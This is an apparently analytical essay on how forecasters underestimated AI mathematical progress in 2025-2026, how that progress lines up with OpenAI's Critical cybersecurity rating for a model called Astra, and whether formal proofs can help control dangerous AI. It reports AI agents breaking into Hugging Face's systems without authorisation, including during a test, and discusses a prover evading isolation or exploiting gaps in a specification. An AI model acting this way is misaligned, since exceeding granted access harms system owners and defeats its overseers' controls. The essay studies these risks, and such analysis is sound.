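| Navier–Stokes claim, 8 September 2026 | Astra rated Critical in cybersecurity, 1 September 2026 | Seven days | No |

In February, an internal OpenAI model attempted all ten First Proof problems, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist thought at least five of the answers were probably correct, after withdrawing a claim about a sixth, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The same month, OpenAI treated a different model, which it had released, as High in cybersecurity.

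The August pair is the most informative because both parts concern the same model, Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI estimated that finding all the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at its public prices. Six days later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Astra therefore had both research-level mathematical skill and, as OpenAI later confirmed, the ability to break into well-protected systems.

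The two September events look just as close together, but they involve different models. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to a newer internal model that was "significantly more capable" than Astra. Astra only translated the proof into Lean. OpenAI started the agents on the problem at about the time it published Astra's Critical rating, to within a day or so, and they found the proof four days later.

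The closeness of these dates is weak evidence by itself, because notable mathematical results came at least every two months or so in 2026. If they were evenly spaced two months apart, a random date would be about 15 days from the nearest one on average, so almost any danger rating would seem to coincide with a mathematical result.

Concern about dangerous skills may have delayed a mathematical milestone, the Navier–Stokes proof. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, one of several such incidents in 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI has been training the model behind the proof since the same day, which suggests that this was the same run.

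### How reliable the ratings are

OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its models have met the thresholds. Some ratings are precautionary. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards anyway. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that the rating meant the model could provide such help.

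The novice trial used models from the same summer and found no significant benefit. If that result also holds for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 is when OpenAI became unable to exclude a dangerous skill, and the skill itself came later. A precautionary rating is sensible for safety, but it would make the skill seem to have arrived earlier than it did.

The evidence for the Critical cyber rating is stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. In that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. However, the definition of Critical requires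 success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few in its announcement.

Outsiders can check mathematical results more easily than danger ratings. OpenAI published formal proofs of the ten August results for anyone to run, with no steps left unproven, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). It can hardly publish working attacks on software that people still use, so accepting the dates of the danger ratings requires much more trust in the company. Those dates also depend on when it chose to test, since a model may have had a dangerous skill for weeks before anyone looked for it.

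### Which skills came first

Whether mathematical or cyberattack skills arrived first depends on which milestones are compared. OpenAI announced the disproof of Erdős' unit distance conjecture in May 2026, about 15 weeks before it first gave a model a Critical cyber rating. But that rating came a week before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim, so cyberattack skills came first if that claim is taken as the decisive mathematical milestone. There is no agreed scale for comparing the difficulty of mathematical results and cyberattacks.

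In biology, AI matched leading virologists on a written test before it won olympiad gold, but it had not measurably helped novices in the laboratory by the summer it won. AI reached the level of human students at using computers some months after the gold medal.

In July 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was that AI would win olympiad gold in 2026, while most participants in the biosecurity study expected AI to beat the best virology team only after 2030. These forecasts put mathematics first by at least four years, but the virology result came about three months before the gold medal. Although the forecasts come from different groups and dates, this is a clear case in which a skill relevant to biological weapons arrived further ahead of forecasts than mathematics did. By contrast, forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory trial, but the trial found no sign that it had.

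For tasks AI can do entirely on a computer, the measured dates are months apart, and the rough comparison of task lengths puts mathematics at most about a year ahead of cyberattack. Mathematics had a clearer lead over practical laboratory work, but the trial tested only mid-2025 models, so we can't use it to date the end of that lead.

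## Why the mathematics forecasts were too slow

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics just before AI developers changed how models solve problems. Once a new method was public, forecasts were fairly accurate and sometimes too optimistic. Forecasters also expected AI to need more of a mathematician's skills than it did, and they probably didn't expect a company to put thousands of agents on one problem. These errors look somewhat worse in the record than they were, because people remember surprises better than forecasts that came true.

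### New methods

The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 had few results to extrapolate from. The published MATH scores came from two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and GPT-2 scored below 15% in nearly every subject. Researchers had tested both models without step-by-step reasoning or majority voting, the two techniques that Minerva used a year later.

A language model writes text one small piece at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each piece. If it must answer 47 × 86 at once, it has to fit the whole multiplication into that amount. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it then only has to add the two numbers to get 4,042. Majority voting means writing many solutions and choosing the most common answer, which works because correct solutions agree on the answer and wrong ones often don't. The gains from these methods were unusually large in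 mathematics. A 2024 paper by Sprague and colleagues, listed on the writer Gwern Branwen's page *‘math’ tag*, is subtitled "Chain-Of-Thought Helps Mainly on Math and Symbolic Reasoning".

The next change was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which OpenAI used to train o3. A model attempts the same problem many times, and a program compares each answer with the key. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in its successful attempts, so nobody has to write out solutions for it to copy. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will produce about ten good examples in 1,000, but a model that never solves it has nothing to learn from. Progress can therefore speed up suddenly once a model starts to solve a few hard problems.

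If new methods caused the errors, forecasts made just before a method arrived should be badly wrong, and later ones much better. Forecasts for MATH and FrontierMath roughly fit this pattern. Those for MATH were far too low just before Minerva and fairly accurate a year later, while those for FrontierMath were far too low before o3 and somewhat too high after it.

Two results fit this explanation less well. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had heard about Minerva by the later stages and still expected too little progress on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU two years in a row, although that test depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning. Some of the error therefore came from underestimating AI progress in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that FrontierMath scores correlate fairly well with scores on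 coding and cybersecurity tests, perhaps because one general ability affects them all.

Forecasters could have given more weight to the possibility of an unknown method, though they could hardly have predicted the methods that emerged. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A commenter on the first Hypermind results suggested using such cases as a base rate for new benchmarks. The commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

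This explanation predicts similar surprises wherever a program can check the result, which includes much of coding and cybersecurity. A late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives some support. The median expert on its panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

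The size of that error is uncertain because the test had only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The best four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models combined. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. Forecasters were also predicting the best score by any model, so a lucky run counts in full.

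Forecasters can also overestimate a method they already know. Some respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey argued that reasoning models would be especially good at the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI thought they were broadly right, but the median forecast was still too high.

### Skills that AI turned out not to need

When Daniel Litt made his bet in March 2025, he thought AI would probably do high-quality mathematical research within the next couple of decades. He later explained his reasoning to Be Giant. A person with the models' knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good mathematics, and the models weren't, so he concluded that they had to be missing something important.

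After AI won olympiad gold that July, Litt said in a comment quoted by Willison that he thought the main obstacles were AI's trouble handling long texts, planning far ahead and staying consistent, along with the unclear rewards and scarce training data in research. He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs.

By August 2026 Litt had concluded that AI gained some of the missing abilities much more easily than he had expected and did not need others. The models still lacked many of the skills people use in research, but they could compensate with abilities far beyond any person's, such as breadth of knowledge. Their best work also covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do", whereas Litt had assumed that an AI able to write one paper worthy of the *Annals* could write any of them.

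Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, describe current models' abilities as uneven. The models can work through long calculations, combine known techniques and search very large numbers of possibilities, but they are weaker at intuition, building theories and finding the right questions to ask. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis fits this description, since Jonathan Keating found that it combined things people had tried separately.

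A forecast question about a theorem usually requires only a correct proof, so an AI can make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. People can also supply the skills it lacks. Alpöge, for example, chose the approach for the Riemann Hypothesis, a kind of judgment that Litt still considered a weakness of AI. Forecasters who waited for an AI with all of a mathematician's skills were therefore waiting for more than most of the questions required.

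If this explanation is right, AI should also succeed early at tasks outside mathematics that mostly require broad knowledge and where a person judges only the result. The virology test fits this pattern, because o3 could draw on much more written biology than any one virologist. Organising a wedding is different because it requires several skills at once, and a very good seating plan does not make up for failing to book a caterer. Ajeya Cotra judged that AI's progress in logistics was roughly as fast as she had forecast.

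The explanation depends heavily on Litt's account of his own mistake. He studied both the models and the mathematics closely, but other forecasters may have been wrong for different reasons.

### Money and effort

OpenAI started its work on Navier–Stokes because its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The company set its newest model to work on all the open ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that they had heard about a result by Anthropic's models and were "curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumour was not quite true, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, and had not solved a Millennium problem.

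OpenAI gave some groups of agents versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that asked for a proof and gave others versions that asked for a disproof. The agents also worked on easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can break down without an outside force. This result persuaded OpenAI to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. They also switched the agents to an improved version of the model partway through.

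If all of the roughly 10,000 agents in the group that found the proof had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for a combined 100 years. The true total is probably lower, because the company added agents during the run.

| Result in 2026 | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| Ten OpenAI results, August | About $2,000 of computing for all ten |
| Euler equations without an outside force, September | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours |
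| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours and 130 billion tokens of output |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, October | Usually one prompt per problem, and three hours of computing per solution on average |
| Riemann Hypothesis, November | About six weeks of work by Alpöge and Claude |

According to Willison, OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) across all the problems they tried in September, which would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. This is consistent with Sébastien Bubeck's estimate of several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The estimate of at least $10 million in Daily Baltic also includes electricity. OpenAI used a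 newer model than Astra, so its actual costs may have been quite different.

Forecasters rarely wrote down how much spending they expected, but they seem to have expected too little. Litt's bet allowed $100,000 per paper, about 1/65 of the Navier–Stokes figure at public prices. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected three leading AI companies to have about half their actual revenue. Someone who underestimates the companies' revenue will probably also underestimate how much they can spend on a problem that earns them nothing.

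Many forecasters also discounted what AI companies said. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In their written reasons, panelists who gave high probabilities for the Millennium problems often cited Demis Hassabis's statement that Google DeepMind might be close to solving one. Those who gave low probabilities mostly didn't mention it or dismissed such statements. One expert on the panel instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

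Heavy spending explains the Navier–Stokes result much better than it explains the others. OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each in computing, which any research group could afford. These figures exclude the cost of training the models, but companies would probably have paid most of that anyway to sell AI for coding and other work.

Mathematicians had also brought the Navier–Stokes problem closer to a solution than many forecasters may have realised. Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed the equations could break down. By 2023 he and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations. Their method layers infinitely many well-behaved flows, but it needed an outside force that was too irregular to meet the prize rules. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. The small group of Metaculus users whose median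 forecast was 2081 may have been unaware of this progress as well as underestimating AI.

Companies also put great effort into coding and cybersecurity, but this would make forecasts too slow only if forecasters failed to anticipate it. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents pointed out that AI companies had staff whose job was to raise scores on that test, and the median forecast was too high. On Cybench, many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing strong results, and the median was too low.

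### Problems with the tests

A milestone can also arrive early because the test was easier than it looked. People raised this concern about FrontierMath soon after its launch in November 2024. Many believed that only Epoch AI could see the problems and answers. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. A post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then complained that nobody had told many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding.

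Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director and Litt's opponent in the bet, apologised in reply. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions, but it had agreed verbally not to use them in training.

Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but the agreement had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

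These assurances did not satisfy everyone. In January 2025, Epoch AI was still preparing the set of 50 problems it needed to check OpenAI's score independently. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until that check was done. Critics wanted the agreement on training put in writing. They added that even without training on the problems, OpenAI could gain an advantage by testing each experimental model on them and keeping whatever changes raised the score.

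The dispute affects how large the surprise was more than whether there was one. Even the lower score that Epoch AI measured for o3 was more than nine times the previous best. Access to an answer key also cannot explain how AI solved open problems, which have no key. Related research could still leak, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products had helped improve its models. It considered this unlikely and noted that the proofs were quite different.

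Scoring only final answers may also have made the models look better than they were. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that problems with a single numerical answer tend to follow familiar patterns, even when their writers try to avoid this. The essay notes that o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 32% on FrontierMath with tools but was worse at olympiad-style proofs than the essay's author had been in ninth grade. Within months, experimental models wrote five complete olympiad proofs, so anyone who took the earlier weakness as a reason to expect olympiad gold much later would have been wrong.

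Errors in the problems, by contrast, made AI look worse than it was. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems the next month, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

These errors may change the verdict on the 2025 survey. If models could earn no credit on a third of the problems, the year's final score of 40.7% would equal about 61% on the valid problems. Respondents who forecast about 51% after seeing o3 overestimated the published score but may have underestimated AI's actual ability. The errors may also explain the result of Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, which combined more than 100 runs by many models and estimated that they would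 together solve less than 70% of the problems, however many more runs were added. If a third of the problems were faulty, even a perfect model would have scored only about 67%.

Faulty scoring also occurs outside mathematics, as in the software tests that rejected correct solutions. The dispute over access is more specific to FrontierMath, but any company that pays for a benchmark and can see its answers would raise the same doubts.

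### Which questions people ask and remember

People usually write forecast questions about tasks at which AI still fails, which leaves more room for fast progress to surprise them than for slow progress. The best score on a benchmark also cannot fall. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the best score was already 6.9%, so their forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. On such questions, even good forecasters would make most of their largest errors by predicting too little progress. Measuring surprise in bits reduces this problem because it uses the probability the forecasters gave to the result.

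Mathematics also produces more memorable surprises than most fields. It has published lists of famous open problems, some with million-dollar prizes, and a field like event planning has no similar list. If this were the whole explanation, mathematics would stand out in anecdotes but not in studies where people forecast several skills in advance and every result was reported.

Until the end of 2025, mathematics did not stand out clearly in such comparisons. The experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally surprised by MATH and MMLU, and of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, the combined median was furthest off on cybersecurity. Selection is a weaker explanation for 2026, because Ajeya Cotra chose five areas before she knew the outcomes, and by August mathematics was further ahead of her forecasts than any of the other four.

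## Whether early proof skill can help safety in time

Some AI safety researchers hope that AI's skill at proofs will help people control AI. An untrusted AI would write a program and a formal proof that the program is safe, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. The plan works best if AI becomes good at proofs before it becomes dangerous. By late 2026, AI's proofs were better than almost anyone had forecast, but at least one of the models that wrote them could also break into well-protected computer systems.

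### The plan

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) divides the work into four steps: discovering how to do a task, specifying what the finished program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. AI could do most of this. People would keep control of the specification, with AI's help, and AI would never write the proof checker.

Suppose a company wants login software that meets this specification: nobody gains access to the computer without valid credentials. An AI writes the software and tries to prove that it meets the specification. If the AI made a mistake or deliberately left a way in, the claim is false, so no valid proof of it exists. The company doesn't need to know the AI's intentions, as long as the specification covers every way in.

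The plan relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. If each step of a proof offers two choices, a blind search for a 40-step proof may have to try about a trillion sequences. An AI that can split the proof into two 20-step parts has to try only about two million. The checker just goes through the finished proof line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for MetaMath, another formal language, that has only 300 lines of code, few enough for people to inspect them all.

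Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give a fuller version of the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot show that a powerful AI is safe. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of how bridges work.

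They also describe an AI that could write the proofs without being dangerous itself. It would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, and it would work only with theorem-proving software. One part would translate statements from published papers into formal language, another would try to prove them, and both would learn from the successes. The AI would know little about the outside world because of its narrow training, and it would have few opportunities to gain power because it could only add theorems to a library.

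The strongest form of this hope is that a theorem-proving AI reaches expert level before other AI systems become dangerous. People could then use it to secure important software in time, without having to trust its proofs or its motives. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes a similar view, that a superhuman theorem-prover would plausibly be easier to build if it did not have to be an agent. It would still need a useful theorem to prove, which depends on the other parts of the plan.

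### What a safety proof needs

Dalrymple and colleagues' plan has three components: a model of the world, a specification and a verifier. The table splits the verifier's work into finding a proof and checking it, then compares the resulting four parts for the Riemann Hypothesis, login software and a machine that makes DNA to order.

| Part | Riemann Hypothesis | Login software | DNA machine |
|---|---|---|---|
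| Model of the world | Unnecessary | How the computer works and what an attacker can do | How any DNA sequence could affect people |
| Specification | Already in Lean's shared library | Nobody gets in without valid credentials | The machine never makes anything harmful |
| Proof | Alpöge and Claude found one in about six weeks | AI can write many proofs of this kind | Impossible until the first two parts exist |
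| Check | Several programs, within a day | A small program | A small program for the proof, experiments for the model |

Progress in mathematics mainly helps with finding proofs. Checking them was already easy, and being better at mathematics does not necessarily mean knowing more about viruses or about what people consider harmful.

### Modelling the world

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that DNA machines should not run without a proof of safety. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool replies that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes formal methods but thinks the general plan only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model used in the proof matches the real world. He would rather spend the time listing what could go wrong and how likely it is.

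Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, that probability is at least 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but the guarantee falls to about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but measuring ε requires the same experiments and judgment that the proof was meant to replace.

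Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But that model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read. The AI would also have to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof must cover everything the AI might do.

The third reply is the most convincing. Every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. This is a good reason to write such models, even if the result is closer to a careful engineering estimate than to a guarantee.

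Another objection comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories appear completely accurate in the conditions where AI operates. They acknowledge a more practical difficulty, which is that determining whether a molecule is poisonous requires not just physics but facts about human cells, many of which biologists don't know.

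People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a proof could cover a whole range of possible human behaviour without predicting what anyone will do. A wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but the proof harder to find. If the range includes a user who does everything the AI recommends and another who always does the opposite, almost no advice is provably safe.

### Specifying what is safe

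A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement expresses the intended claim, so people have to check that themselves. Experts have done this for the Riemann Hypothesis, but no vetted statement exists for "this system will not cause harm".

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases.

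A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but it may stop tracking harm once an AI tries to satisfy it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the specification limits hospital admissions, an AI could meet it by keeping sick people away from hospitals.

Even physical security is hard to specify. Supporters and critics of the plan once discussed a bet on whether anyone could pick a lock that had a formal proof of security. A reader asked them to define picking, and wondered whether it would include a robot arm taking the key from its owner's pocket and opening the lock. Another participant thought any definition would have gaps and preferred to let an arbiter decide. That option isn't available for a proof, which has to be about a precise statement.

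It is also easier to specify that a program resists attack than that it never attacks anything else. Proving that login software is secure requires describing that software and what an attacker can do to it, but proving that an AI agent will never damage another computer would require describing every computer it might reach, including flaws nobody has discovered. A ban on obviously malicious actions would not be enough, because a sequence of ordinary requests could trigger one of those flaws.

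Supporters reply that people can specify the safety of a whole system without defining everything inside it. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels. Some useful specifications are fairly narrow, such as a requirement that a computer chip not work outside a certain area. AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. These replies are strongest for products with a limited purpose and much weaker for a general AI assistant.

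### AI's record on software

*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) has the best figures on software. It reports that AI's success rate at automatically verifying programs rose from 68% to 96% in one year. It also reports that in "vericoding", where AI writes code along with a proof that the code is correct, AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language designed for this purpose), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

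Dafny finds many steps of a proof automatically, which probably explains much of the difference. The Lean figure is also probably far out of date. Less than a year after Tegmark's talk, Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. That was mathematics, not software, but it required the same ability to write long proofs that a checker will accept.

If a program has 100 parts and AI can verify 96% of them, people have to verify the other four themselves or leave them without a guarantee. An attacker may then concentrate on those four. Tegmark's team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal, which would test whether it works on a large program that people use.

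There is less evidence on how well AI writes specifications, but people often write them badly. Programmers wrote the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, which were in effect specifications, for small, well-understood repairs. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath show that errors are common in mathematics problems too.

Proofs about the AI models themselves are much further away. *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that even a small language model has a few billion adjustable numbers, far too many for formal tools to handle usefully. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want AI to turn what it has learned into ordinary software that people would use instead of the original model. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent models will be able to convert a larger share of their knowledge this way.

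The talk's speaker doubts that such software could compete with AI models at the tasks those models do best. He adds that an AI tool becomes an agent once someone asks it for the best action, carries out the answer automatically and repeats the process. A developer can do this with a few lines of code, so a promise to build only tools would be hard to keep.

Tegmark and Omohundro have a related worry that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can explain its own knowledge as code. If so, their method would become available only after the AI it was meant to control. They suggest that having a second AI examine the first one's internal workings might avoid this problem, but researchers had only begun to do this.

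### Faster progress than the plan assumed

Supporters of formal guarantees knew they might have little time. Goldhaber and Omohundro opened their 2024 account of the plan, *Provably Safe AI*, by predicting that AI would probably reach human level by 2027. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. The forecast about theorem proving came true and was probably too cautious.

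The same progress disrupted a programme that was trying to carry out the plan. The British funding agency ARIA had hired Dalrymple to direct research on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and part of the budget was for specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would improve the tools instead, because general AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA moved £18 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*.

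This was a sensible use of money if general models were going to write the proofs anyway. But it gave up an advantage of the original plan, because a general model learns about much more than mathematics and computer science.

### Mathematics as a warning sign

Progress in mathematics may also be a sign that dangerous AI is coming sooner. In 2022 Christiano wrote that an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

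A gold medal would have raised Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. This implies that he thought gold was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Since his overall forecast for gold was 8%, those two probabilities would be 12.8% and 6.4%. Without gold, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would have fallen only slightly, to about 23.7%.

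He also wrote that gold might raise his probability of a very sudden rise in AI's abilities from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. But he had said in advance that he would change his views somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. That happened, so by his own account the 2025 result should have less than doubled the odds.

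Even so, by his reasoning, a gold medal shows that AI is getting better at the proofs the safety plan needs, but also suggests that there is less time to develop the plan's models and specifications. The medal is good news for the plan if the main obstacle was finding proofs, but if it was specifying harm, the main effect is to leave less time for that work.

Yudkowsky saw the Riemann proof as a much stronger warning. According to Understanding AI, he compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and nuclear weapons need about 90%.

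His claim that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign has some basis. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to do so. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces the idea, with some uncertainty, to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In this version, the AI kills everyone in the process.

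The story is mainly about specifications, and almost any hard problem would serve equally well. "Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" fully specifies what a proof checker must verify, but not what an agent should leave alone. The story is not a prediction that an AI able to find the proof will have other dangerous abilities. Yudkowsky may have had other discussions in mind, but this thought experiment gives his claim only limited support.

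The opposite view is that the intelligence needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Understanding AI suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Cotra's results for mathematics and logistics give this some support. But Understanding AI also notes that the Riemann proof seems to resemble the mathematical work that improves AI models. If it does, skill in mathematics and code could speed up progress in everything else.

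### Whether the same models are dangerous

All of these positions depend partly on whether the models that write the proofs already have dangerous skills.

| System | Proofs | Dangerous skills |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Olympiad problems, in formal language | None apparent |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Ten open problems, with formal proofs | Rated Critical in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI's newer internal model, 2026 | Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Unclear, though OpenAI called it significantly more capable than Astra |
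| Internal version of Claude, 2026 | Riemann Hypothesis, with Alpöge | Unclear, because the announcement did not say which version |

AlphaProof is the closest system to the harmless prover that Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. It helped reach the olympiad silver standard about nine months before o3 matched leading virologists, so a specialised prover came before at least one dangerous skill. But it was far from able to secure the world's software. A year after the silver result, general models had overtaken it on olympiad problems, and in late 2025 AI still failed most of Tegmark's Lean tasks.

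Astra's early proof skill can help safety in time. Developers could still build a specialised prover, perhaps by training it on general models' proofs, but they have less reason to do so when a model they already sell can write the proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro's version of the plan can work even if the prover is dangerous, because the checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever wrote them. However, the checker protects people only from what the AI submits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while they were supposed to be taking a test, and an AI could do the same while it was supposed to be writing a proof. Its developers would have to isolate it until the checker had approved its work. A dangerous AI might also notice a gap in the specification and write software that exploits the gap but still comes with a valid proof.

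Astra's abilities support Yudkowsky's view that advanced mathematics and danger go together. General progress could have improved both skills without one producing the other, but a warning sign only has to appear alongside the danger. Timing is a bigger problem. OpenAI rated Astra Critical more than 11 weeks before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, so the proof came too late to warn of cyberattack. Olympiad gold was a more useful warning because it came 13 months before the rating. Neither result gave advance warning of o3's skill at virology.

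Even if AI's abilities stay limited to mathematics and code, they include cyberattack, so the view that mathematical skill transfers little to other fields is less reassuring than it seems. That view is better supported for physical laboratory work, where novices using mid-2025 models gained no measurable benefit, and for everyday tasks such as organising events.

Cybersecurity is also where formal proofs can help most, because both the software and the attacker's possible actions are relatively easy to describe. Defenders have to secure whole systems, often with decades-old code, against attackers who need to find only one flaw. But a proof rules out every attack that its specification covers, including attacks by future, more capable AI models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications of its tools.
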